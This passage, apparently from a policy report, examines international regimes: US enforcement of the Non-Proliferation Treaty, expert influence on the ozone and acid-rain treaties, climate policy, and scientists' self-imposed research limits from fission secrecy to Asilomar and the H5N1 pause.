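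Barrett's model shows how either method could work. In the earlier example, restraint cost each of ten countries 3.5 and brought every country 1, so none would restrain itself alone. Suppose one of the ten is much larger and gains 4.5 whenever any country restrains itself. It will restrain itself without a treaty. Each of the other nine loses 2.5 by restraining itself, but the large country can pay each of them 3 and still gain 1.5 from each, or threaten each with a penalty above 2.5. If the large country weakens and its gain drops to 2, it would lose by paying the others, because each would need more than 2.5.

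The theory therefore predicts that regimes will weaken as the hegemon does. The American share of the output of the rich industrial countries fell from 58 per cent in 1953 to 40 per cent in 1970, and all three scholars expected trade to suffer. Webb and Krasner found that trade kept growing faster than the world economy. This counts only moderately against the theory, because the American share stopped falling after 1970 and stayed at about 40 per cent.

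*After Hegemony* (Keohane 1984) gives another reason why the trade regime lasted. It accepts that American power helped create the post-war economic regimes, but argues that regimes are easier to maintain than to create. For example, if a regime costs 30 to set up and 2 a year to run, and brings its members 3 a year, they would need 30 years to recover the set-up cost, so they might never create it. But if a hegemon has already paid that cost, they gain 1 a year by keeping the regime.

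Keohane was writing about trade, money and oil. A regime that has to stop governments from arming themselves may need more enforcement year after year. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the best-documented example.

### From the Baruch Plan to the NPT

In 1946 the United States had the world's largest economy and the only nuclear weapons, but it could not create a nuclear regime. That June its delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented the United Nations with a revised version of the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, under which an international authority would control uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. Baruch had added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were in place, whereas the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The plan went no further after the Soviet Union refused to support it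 in a vote that December.

Hatz reports that scholars blame the failure on the emerging Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. The Soviet Union also saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. It had reason to, because it would have had to stop its own bomb project, which led to a test in 1949, while the Americans kept what they had learned from theirs.

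By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both had large nuclear arsenals, and each had seen a partner build its own bomb. France tested one in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966. China broke with Moscow and tested one in 1964. Soviet leaders worried most about West Germany getting nuclear weapons, and they objected to an American proposal for a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and multinational crews. Washington dropped the proposal, and in August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

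*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) traces this cooperation to the superpowers' trouble with their own allies. In a review that Maddux (2017) introduces in *Article Review Forum 68*, the historian Leopoldo Nuti gives more weight to West Germany and to each superpower's ability by then to destroy the other. On either account, the superpowers agreed only after they had built their own arsenals, when a rule against new nuclear powers required them to give up very little.

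The treaty they opened for signature in 1968 was a bargain. Other states agreed to forgo the bomb and accept inspections. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. Röhrlich observes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that governments adopted the instruments they were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof ones. For example, they would not make the treaty permanent, so they agreed to decide after 25 years whether to extend it.

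### How the United States enforced it

India, which had not signed the NPT, tested a nuclear device in 1974. The main exporters of nuclear technology, including the Soviet Union, then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common rules in 1978. Members agreed to require inspections of what they sold and to be cautious about exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants. The group is informal, so it could include France, which did not join the NPT until 1992. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) argues that without such a cartel, more suppliers enter the market and compete harder for buyers.

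The United States could also loosen these rules when it wanted to. In 2008 it persuaded the group to exempt India from a rule against selling to countries that did not accept inspections of all their nuclear sites.

American pressure on allies was more direct. In 1970 the United States announced that it would withdraw about 20,000 troops from South Korea, and President Park Chung-hee began a secret nuclear weapons programme. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 but still planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States threatened to withhold loans for power reactors and to reconsider the alliance, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in early 1976. Taiwan ratified the treaty in 1970 but also kept working towards a bomb. The United States made Taiwan stop work on reprocessing in 1977 and shut down a large research reactor in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist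 defected.

In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that threatened to cut off American aid to countries that pursued nuclear weapons. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that such sanctions seem to fail because people look only at the countries that had ignored the threat, most of which carried on after they were sanctioned.

Suppose 20 governments want nuclear weapons. Fifteen depend on American trade and protection, and give up the idea when the United States threatens sanctions. The other five go ahead, the United States imposes sanctions, and one of them stops. Anyone who studies only the sanctions that were imposed will find a success rate of one in five, although the policy stopped 16 of the 20 governments.

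Miller tested the argument with data on countries from 1950 to 2000, a list of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that since the late 1970s only isolated, inward-looking governments had pursued the bomb. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Miller extended the point to civilian nuclear power. A country with power reactors is technically closer to a bomb, as Fuhrmann had argued, but others are more likely to notice a weapons programme there, and it has more to lose from sanctions.

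Threats work less well when the target can turn to another great power, which is why Coe and Vaynman describe the regime as collusion between two superpowers. By cooperating, Washington and Moscow shared the burden of enforcement, and neither could exploit the other's quarrel with an ally. In August 1977, for instance, the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. South Africa abandoned the test under pressure from Western governments, though it later built several bombs. The superpowers could manage to coerce a few countries only because most others complied voluntarily under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

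Cooperation had limits when other interests were at stake. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, said his government still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

*A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025) concludes from such exceptions that one dominant power enforces the rules better than two. After the Soviet Union collapsed, countries that resisted American pressure had nobody else to turn to. In 1995 the United States got the NPT extended indefinitely, although a large majority of members wanted to tie the extension to progress on disarmament. The two superpowers together had failed to secure an indefinite term in the 1960s. But India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and North Korea did so in 2006, when American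 dominance was near its height. Dominance was therefore more effective at keeping countries in the treaty than at stopping the few that were determined to have a bomb.

### Did the treaty make the difference?

Many countries may have gone without nuclear weapons because an ally protected them or because they had no use for a bomb. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, quote a Brazilian navy minister of the early 1980s who said that building one would be "stupid" because Brazil faced no threats. (His own navy was secretly learning to enrich uranium at the time, officially for submarine reactors.) The explanations predict different things, so the record can help to separate them:

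| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What did happen |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty's rules | Countries stop weapons work when they join | Taiwan and Iraq joined and carried on |
| American pressure | Dependent countries stop when threatened, and isolated ones do not | Taiwan and South Korea stopped; North Korea did not |
| Security guarantees | Allies seek a bomb when their protection weakens | South Korea began its programme when American troops were leaving |
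| Lack of interest | Few countries look into getting a bomb | More than 30 did |

*Durable Institution Under Fire* gives the count of 30. With that many countries, lack of interest can't be the whole explanation, although most of them never got far and some lost interest on their own. Argentina and Brazil, for example, opened their nuclear sites to each other in 1991, after both had returned to civilian rule, and joined the NPT only in 1995 and 1998, respectively.

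Pressure is harder to separate from protection, because the countries that depend most on the United States are usually the ones it defends. In South Korea the two worked together, because the United States threatened to withdraw its protection. In the forum that Maddux introduced, the historian Hal Brands asks how much the American promise mattered in such places and how much the troops backing it mattered. South Korea began a weapons programme as American troops left, even though its alliance treaty remained in force, which suggests that the troops mattered a good deal.

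Guarantees also come from great powers, so if guarantees explain the restraint of American allies, the treaty deserves less credit but great powers do not. The treaty seems to have helped mainly by making its rules easier for others to enforce. Inspections made cheating riskier, and governments that had joined had little ground to complain when the United States held them to their promise.

The NPT is graded "partial". Without American pressure, South Korea and Taiwan would probably have gone further towards a bomb. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime as a whole substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, though earlier studies found a smaller effect. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are the serious exceptions.

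### Treaties without the strongest states

Governments have also made treaties over the objections of the main military powers, as they did when they banned antipersonnel mines. The 2008 convention on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, has more than 100 members, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined. Its members have destroyed nearly 1.5 million of the weapons. Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions since 2022, the United States sent some to Ukraine in 2023, and Lithuania left the convention in March 2025. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has done less because its members had none to destroy.

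These treaties changed their members' behavior but did not stop the largest users. The great powers stayed out to keep weapons they considered useful, so these few cases aren't enough to tell whether the weapons' military utility or the lack of great-power support matters more.

The United States signed the tobacco convention but never ratified it, and more than 180 members have carried on without American ratification. They can improve their citizens' health by taxing cigarettes whatever the United States does. A great power's absence matters most when members need outsiders to show restraint too, as with weapons treaties, because giving up a weapon makes a country safer only if its enemies do the same.

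### The NPT in late 2026

The treaty's members met in New York in April and May 2026 for their five-yearly review and failed to agree on a final document, as they had in 2015 and 2022. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, while Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. When the conference's president then sought agreement on a purely procedural decision, Russia, China and Iran blocked it, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

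The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out that the treaty's legal obligations remain in place, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Several earlier conferences had failed without lasting damage. The great powers were also still cooperating on some things. Flatoff and Kimball write that the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. They agreed on protecting their own arsenals, but not on what to do about a country suspected of wanting nuclear weapons.

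Iran is the harder test of enforcement. CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) notes that a threat deters only if the target believes it can avoid punishment by complying. As Perkovich points out in *No Losers*, Iran was complying with the 2015 nuclear deal when the United States left it in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran then enriched far more uranium than the deal allowed. American and Israeli air strikes in June 2025 badly damaged its nuclear programme but also ended most inspections, and the two countries went to war with Iran again in February 2026. Other governments may conclude that a country with a nuclear bomb would not have been attacked.

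American leverage has declined elsewhere too. *The End of Inhibition* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) reports that the United States had supplied only four of the 33 foreign-built power reactors begun since 2000, while Russia and China had supplied 19. In 2014 Vietnam refused to make a binding promise not to enrich uranium, and the United States had to accept a non-binding one because Japan and Russia were offering reactors on easier terms. The paper also attributes the decline to political polarisation, which makes other countries doubt that an American promise will last beyond the next election.

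Those doubts now affect allies. South Korean politicians have openly discussed building a bomb as North Korea has developed missiles that can reach American cities. In April 2023 South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build one, and the United States agreed to consult it more closely on nuclear planning and to send forces to the region more visibly. Anderson and colleagues describe this as Washington having to "pay more" for the same restraint. In November 2025 the United States went further and backed South Korea's plans for nuclear-powered submarines and civilian enrichment, which would also shorten South Korea's path to a bomb.

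Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament in March 2025 that Poland should look into options involving nuclear weapons, and France offered to discuss how its arsenal might protect its neighbours. A French guarantee would fit Keohane's argument, because other countries would take over part of the hegemon's work. A similar arrangement would be much harder in East Asia, where the United States is the only nuclear power that protects South Korea and Japan.

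## Does scientific agreement produce regulation?

A great power can enforce a rule, but its power doesn't explain why it wants that rule. No government would have spent money or influence on protecting the ozone layer before chemists warned that CFCs threatened it. Krasner listed knowledge among the causes of regimes. In his *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization*, Haas (1992) explained how knowledge might shape policy through what he called epistemic communities.

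### How experts shape policy

An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members may come from different disciplines, but Haas required them to share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. The policy aim distinguishes an epistemic community from a profession. Most atmospheric chemists of the 1980s agreed that chlorine destroys ozone, but by this definition only those who also wanted limits on CFCs belonged to the epistemic community.

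In Haas's theory, officials may not know where their country's interest lies when a policy's effects are hard to estimate or its success depends on what other countries do, so they ask experts to interpret the evidence. Experts who share an interpretation can tell each government what is at stake and which policies would help. Some take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their views become part of routine policymaking. Because the experts' network crosses borders, governments hear similar advice and their policies converge. Haas added that this cooperation may continue after the states that first backed it lose the power to compel others, much as Keohane argued about trade.

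Haas wrote that the distribution of power still strongly affects how far governments follow experts' advice. John Ikenberry, a contributor to the special issue, studied British and American planning for the post-war economy and found that experts could agree only in areas removed from political conflict.

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the concept of epistemic communities had developed little since 1992 and that most research consisted of single case studies, usually of scientists. Scholars who choose cases where a treaty followed expert advice will miss cases where governments ignored the experts. In 1946, for example, many atomic scientists campaigned for the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. According to AI Safety Fundamentals' compilation, the scientists' new prominence brought the plan attention in the press and in government, but the plan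 still failed.

### Mediterranean pollution and missile defence

Haas developed his theory by studying pollution in the Mediterranean. In 1975 the coastal governments adopted an action plan that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) had prepared. Many worried mainly about oil from tankers, and Algeria suspected that broader rules would slow its industrial growth. UNEP's staff and the marine scientists who worked with them believed that most pollution came from land, through sewage, factory waste and rivers. UNEP gave laboratories around the sea equipment and training to measure it. Scientists in those laboratories then advised their governments, which signed a protocol on pollution from land in 1980.

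Haas found that countries took stronger measures where these marine scientists had gained influence in government, and that Algeria came to support the plan. This comparison between countries is better evidence than the treaty alone, but governments that already cared about pollution may have been more willing to listen to the scientists. A signed protocol also doesn't show that the sea became cleaner, or that scientists kept their influence once the plan was running. Frantzi and Lovett, in *Is science the driving force in the operation of environmental regimes?*, treated how the plan operated as a separate question from how it began. Balsiger, Cugusi and VanDeveer, looking back after 40 years in *Still Saving the Mediterranean*, still considered Haas's account highly relevant.

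In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) applied the theory to nuclear arms control. Nobody had fought a war with nuclear weapons on both sides, so American strategists and scientists such as Thomas Schelling relied on abstract models. They concluded that missile defences could make war more likely.

Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 900 of the other's. The 100 that survive can still devastate the attacker, so neither side attacks. Now suppose one country builds a defence that can stop 100 missiles. It would be almost useless against an attack by all 1,000, but it could stop the whole retaliation after a surprise attack. The other country therefore has reason to build more missiles, or to strike first in a crisis.

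Members of this group joined or advised the Kennedy administration. In June 1967 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put their argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who saw nothing wrong with defending his country. American scientists also made the case to Soviet colleagues at private conferences. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites with 100 interceptors at each site. Adler credits the American experts with a key role in creating the shared idea of arms control behind such agreements.

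But some supporters of the ABM Treaty did not accept the theory. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) points out that the treaty served people who wanted disarmament, stability or an advantage over the other side. President Nixon's own missile-defence plan had barely survived a Senate vote in 1969, so he had reason to trade away a system that Congress might not pay for. The historian James Cameron writes that the 1972 agreements fitted Schelling's ideas well, but that by 1985 Schelling thought arms control had "gone off the tracks". Schelling's view of its purpose had not changed, so the success of 1972 probably owed a good deal to politics. Maas argues from the nuclear experience that organised experts could also bring about limits on military AI, but they would probably need allies with other motives.

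### What scientists knew about ozone in 1987

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer and proposed a mechanism. CFCs hardly break down in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, because further reactions free it after each one. Laboratory work and measurements soon supported the main steps, but estimates of the ozone loss kept changing. The table shows how much ozone the US National Academy of Sciences expected the world to lose eventually if CFC emissions stayed constant.

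| Year of report | Expected loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% |
| 1979 | About 16% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

Regulation did not rise and fall with these estimates. The United States banned most CFC aerosols before the highest estimate appeared. In March 1985, soon after the lowest, governments signed the Vienna Convention, in which they promised research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs.

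The ozone hole did not prompt the Vienna Convention, which countries had already adopted when three British scientists reported the hole in May 1985. A reference manual for American judges put the discovery eight years after Molina and Rowland's paper. *More Problems with the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges*, published by the American think tank AEI, points out that the gap was eleven years. The manual's earlier date makes it seem that the discovery came before the diplomacy.

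Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists agreed on what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. No model had predicted the hole. Scientists still disagreed about whether chlorine, winds or solar activity was responsible, and the negotiators set the issue aside. That month, research aircraft flying from Chile were finding low ozone where chlorine monoxide, a product of the suspected reaction between chlorine and ozone, was high. NASA announced the first results two weeks after the signing. In March 1988, a panel reported that ozone was also falling over the northern hemisphere, but *Ozone and climate governance* (Grundmann 2018) notes that even this panel agreed only on the decline and not on its causes.

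The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol therefore knew that CFCs were building up and could release chlorine that destroys ozone. But they had no agreed measurement of worldwide ozone loss and no agreed explanation of the Antarctic ozone hole.

### Haas against Litfin

Haas credits an epistemic community with framing the ozone problem and identifying policies to deal with it. His chart of its members, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, includes Rowland and Molina but also Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator. Counting a negotiator as a member weakens the test of the community's influence, because a community that includes the people who wrote the treaty will look influential.

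Litfin (1994), in *Ozone Discourses*, also gives experts a large role but argues that how they framed uncertain evidence mattered more than any consensus. The experts persuaded politicians to think in generations instead of electoral terms. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, projected that if CFC use kept growing, Americans alive then or born by 2075 would suffer more than 150 million extra skin cancers, over 3 million of them fatal. These figures depended on assumptions about many decades of CFC use, but they made a small percentage loss of ozone much easier to grasp. Litfin also argues that the ozone hole created a sense of crisis even though the negotiators had officially ignored it. India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct*, a review of the book, explains that Litfin sees knowledge and power as influencing each other.

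Governments' positions before Montreal support Litfin. American and European officials had access to the same assessments, but the United States first sought a near phase-out, while the European Community offered far less. Grundmann notes that European producers cited scientific uncertainty, while American ones wanted rules that also bound their rivals. The protocol's 50 per cent cut was a compromise between governments, not a threshold that scientists had found. Emissions had to fall by about 85 per cent to stop levels of the main CFCs in the air from rising.

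Haas's account fits the next three years better. As the evidence grew stronger, Britain dropped its opposition to deeper cuts, and in 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production. The protocol made this easier because it requires expert panels to review the evidence at least every four years and lets members tighten limits on chemicals already covered without ratifying a new treaty.

### How a model divided up Europe's sulphur cuts

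Experts had even more direct influence on Europe's rules against acid rain. The Helsinki Protocol required the same 30 per cent cut from each country, regardless of where its sulphur fell. For the protocol's successor, signed in Oslo in 1994, governments used RAINS, a computer model developed by researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, to help set a different limit for each country.

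The RAINS model combined the cost of cutting emissions in each country with calculations of where the wind carried those emissions. It used maps of "critical loads", the amounts of acid that soils and lakes can absorb without known damage. It then searched for the cheapest set of national cuts that would meet a target for each area.

An invented example shows why those cuts are unequal. Countries A and B each emit 400,000 tonnes of sulphur a year. A tenth of A's sulphur and a twentieth of B's fall on a group of lakes, which receive 60,000 tonnes in total against a target of 40,000. Removing a tonne of emissions costs €600 in A and €200 in B, and B can remove at most 300,000 tonnes. Keeping one tonne out of the lakes costs €600 / 0.1 = €6,000 in A but only €200 / 0.05 = €4,000 in B, so the model uses all of B's possible cuts before any of A's.

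| Plan | Cut in A | Cut in B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal percentage cuts | 133,000 tonnes (33%) | 133,000 tonnes (33%) | €107 million |
| Cheapest cuts | 50,000 tonnes (13%) | 300,000 tonnes (75%) | €90 million |

Both plans meet the target, but the cheaper one gives most of the work to the country that pollutes the lakes less. The model can identify that plan, but it doesn't determine whether A should help pay for it.

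European governments could not reach the critical loads everywhere, so they aimed to close 60 per cent of the gap between sulphur deposition in 1990 and those loads. They then bargained over the model's results. Germany promised to cut its emissions by 83 per cent from the 1980 level by 2000, and Spain by 35 per cent. Britain promised 80 per cent but had until 2010.

Governments trusted the model partly because they had supplied much of its data. A European monitoring network had also been tracking sulphur across borders since the late 1970s. The shared science therefore came partly from earlier cooperation, and it also helped bring about the new limits. The effect of the limits themselves on pollution is less clear, because British power companies were already switching from coal to gas and Eastern Europe's heavy industry had collapsed.

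### Why climate science did not lead to similar limits

*The role of expertise in governance processes* describes a "linear model" of policy, in which settling the science ends political disputes and leads to good decisions. Climate change is strong evidence against this model. Governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess the research, and in 2021 the panel called human influence on warming unequivocal. Yet global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about two thirds higher in 2024 than in 1990.

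International limits on greenhouse gas emissions have been weak. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their emissions by an average of 5 per cent, but the United States never ratified it. The 2015 Paris Agreement aims to hold warming to between 1.5 and 2 degrees, but each government sets its own emissions target.

Uncertainty about the size of the warming problem was probably not the main obstacle to regulation. Grundmann argues that science could not tell governments how much warming to expect, and that the problem could be anything from minimal to catastrophic depending on the true figure. In 2013 the IPCC estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually cause 1.5 to 4.5 degrees of warming, the same range that American scientists had given in 1979. But the IPCC narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4 degrees in 2021, and governments did not respond with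 binding limits.

Grundmann's other explanation, that science cannot determine how much danger to accept, is more convincing. The 1992 climate convention aims to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. Scientists can estimate how far the sea will rise, but they cannot establish whether cheaper energy elsewhere justifies flooding a low-lying island. Grundmann lists twelve proposed responses, from carbon taxes and nuclear power to vegetarian diets and the abolition of capitalism, and doubts that scientific advice could settle the disputes over them.

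He calls ozone depletion a "tame" problem, with a recognisable solution, and climate change a "wicked" one, which people can only manage. Five companies in four countries dominated CFC production, while every country burns fossil fuels or clears land.

The distinction is useful, but easier to draw in hindsight. In the 1970s nobody had a good replacement for CFCs in refrigerators, so ozone depletion looked much less tame then. Grundmann also writes that developing countries played no role in the ozone treaty, although China and India joined only after richer countries had agreed to help pay. Climate change may also become more manageable as technology improves. The cost of solar electricity fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023, which made emissions cuts easier to accept without settling the arguments about values.

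### Which kind of agreement matters?

Scientists can agree that a harm exists, how large it is, or what to do about it.

| Decision | Does the harm exist? | How large is it? | What should governments do? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1987 | Probably | Disputed | Cut CFCs, by a disputed amount | 50% cut |
| Ozone, 1990 | Yes | Better measured | End CFC production | Phase-out |
| Sulphur, 1994 | Yes | Mapped by area | Make the cuts the model found cheapest | Binding national limits |
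| Climate, 2015 | Yes | Wide range | Disputed | Voluntary national targets |

Scientists agreed that climate change was harmful, but their agreement was not enough to produce strong limits on emissions. Full agreement was not necessary either, since the United States banned most CFC aerosols based on a plausible mechanism for ozone loss and very uncertain estimates of its size. But experts did broadly accept the mechanism, and governments would have had little reason to act without it. Estimates of ozone loss were falling when diplomacy began, so agreement on the size of the harm seems to have mattered less.

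The strongest limits have come where there was agreement on what to do, though scientists can't create that agreement alone. Ending CFC production was easier to agree on because there were few producers and substitutes were being developed, so these cases can't show how much the agreement itself contributed to the limits.

Scientific agreement also seems to do more to tighten a regime than to start one. The ozone and sulphur treaties began with modest promises, which governments strengthened as shared monitoring and assessment improved. Governments regularly review the evidence on climate too, but under the Paris Agreement each decides for itself how to respond.

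## When do scientists keep to limits they set themselves?

Scientists can also restrict their own research before any government acts on their advice. The table compares five such efforts, with separate rows for the two attempts to keep work on nuclear fission secret.

| Case | Who asked | What they wanted to stop | How long it held | Who broke it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | A few refugee physicists | Publication on chain reactions | About three weeks | A team in Paris | Government research in Britain and Germany |
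| Fission, 1940 | The same group, then a committee | Publication on fission | Until official secrecy replaced it | Nobody known, once the committee was running | Wartime secrecy |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | 11 biologists | Two types of experiment | Seven months | Nobody known | Rules tied to research grants |
| H5N1 influenza, 2012 | 39 flu researchers | Making the virus spread more easily | One year | Nobody known | American funding rules, rewritten several times |
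| Heritable genome editing, 2015 | Biologists and an international summit | Pregnancies from edited embryos | Since 2015 | He Jiankui, in 2018 | Prison for He Jiankui and a new Chinese law |
| Mirror life, 2024 | 38 scientists | Building mirror-image bacteria | Since 2024 | Nobody known | An American ban on federal funding |

### Nuclear fission, 1939 and 1940

A neutron can split a uranium nucleus and release energy. In January 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that if each split released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might power a bomb. Only two teams were then doing the experiment that would settle this, one at Columbia University in New York and one under Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that physicists might need to stop publishing.

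Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes the plan that Szilard and his friends drew up. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to record who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and the editor of the main American journal agreed to help. Enrico Fermi, the most prominent physicist at Columbia, disliked the idea but accepted the majority's view.

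Joliot-Curie refused in early April to withhold results. His team believed in open science, doubted that everyone else would keep quiet, and feared losing funding for nuclear power research if rivals published first. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees with little standing at Columbia. A news release had also wrongly reported that Americans had announced the same finding. The French team then published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons, and physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

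The second attempt began in February 1940, when Szilard withheld one of his own papers. That June, as France was falling, Gregory Breit, a member of the US National Academy of Sciences, asked journal editors to send him any paper on fission. He told authors that he expected to publish their work eventually, with its original date. Within weeks his committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any government involvement.

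Weart suggests that this secrecy might have affected the war. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi found in 1940 that carbon absorbs very few, and a senior colleague persuaded him to keep the figure secret. German scientists concluded that carbon absorbed too many and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data. The absorption of Germany's best graphite was 7.7 millibarns, a measure of how likely a nucleus is to capture a neutron. That was barely under the limit of 7.8 that a German physicist had calculated for a reactor. The American graphites ranged from 4.1 to 5.5, and the best of them came from an unusually pure coke found in Pennsylvania. The German graphite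 contained too much boron. A German army review in 1942 recognised that it contained some boron, but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make.

The Germans would have learned from Fermi's figure that pure carbon worked, but not where to get it in wartime. The secrecy about carbon therefore probably made little difference. Breit's committee was also too late to hide the first step towards plutonium, which two physicists at Berkeley published in June 1940 without seeing its importance. The next month Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the German army that a reactor might produce a new explosive element.

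### Recombinant DNA

The biologists who called for a halt in 1974 had far more standing than Szilard. They included some leaders of the field, and the National Academy of Sciences backed their letter. The halt lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace it with precautions that increased with the risk. Researchers could do low-risk experiments in an ordinary laboratory. Riskier ones needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and a few remained off limits.

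In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these precautions into rules for everyone it funded. A biologist who broke the rules could lose a grant, whereas the 1974 letter carried no penalty. Asilomar also influenced the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide, according to ORF Middle East.

Scientists soon had commercial reasons to break the rules. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing others to copy the insulin gene, which could lead to a valuable drug. The team used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the results and repeated the work with a certified one.

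Critics object more to who chose the questions than to the precautions. The organisers left biological warfare and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, and most participants were scientists with an interest in continuing the research. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose and lift the moratorium. The narrow agenda made it possible to agree in less than four days, but it didn't settle the matter for the public. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments at Harvard and MIT until a panel of residents had reviewed them.

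The halt also could not bind scientists working in secret. The Soviet Union was building up Biopreparat in these years and later used genetic engineering in its weapons research.

We grade the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments as "temporary". It made biologists put off experiments they were able and eager to do. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979 as evidence grew that most of the experiments were safe, so the halt may have prevented little harm.

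### The pause on H5N1 research

By early 2012 the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had just altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012, after a public outcry, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other researchers announced a 60-day halt to such experiments. They later extended the halt, and ended it after a year.

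The halt delayed further experiments but did not stop publication of the two studies that had caused the outcry. An American advisory board first asked the journals to leave out the methods, then reversed its advice in March 2012, by 12 votes to 6 in Fouchier's case. Both papers appeared in full that year.

After several accidents at government laboratories in 2014, the United States stopped funding some gain-of-function research, and from 2017 it reviewed proposals case by case. A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

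The replacement, which the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July, bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could seriously harm society by making a biological agent more transmissible or changing it in other listed ways. An independent board will review borderline projects, and a researcher who fails to report forbidden work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Stopping privately funded work would require a new law, but universities that take federal money for life sciences must report such research even when someone else pays for it.

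Microbiologists disagree about which research the policy should restrict. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that safer facilities would be better than a prohibition (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Around half of the 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance.

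### Heritable genome editing

Editing an embryo's DNA changes every cell of the resulting child, who can pass the changes on. In 2015, as the gene-editing tool CRISPR made this much easier, a group that included Berg and Baltimore called for restraint. That December an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. It did not say who would decide when these conditions had been met. In 2017 the American academies of science and medicine concluded that trials might be acceptable under strict conditions, and He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, cited their report to support his own plans.

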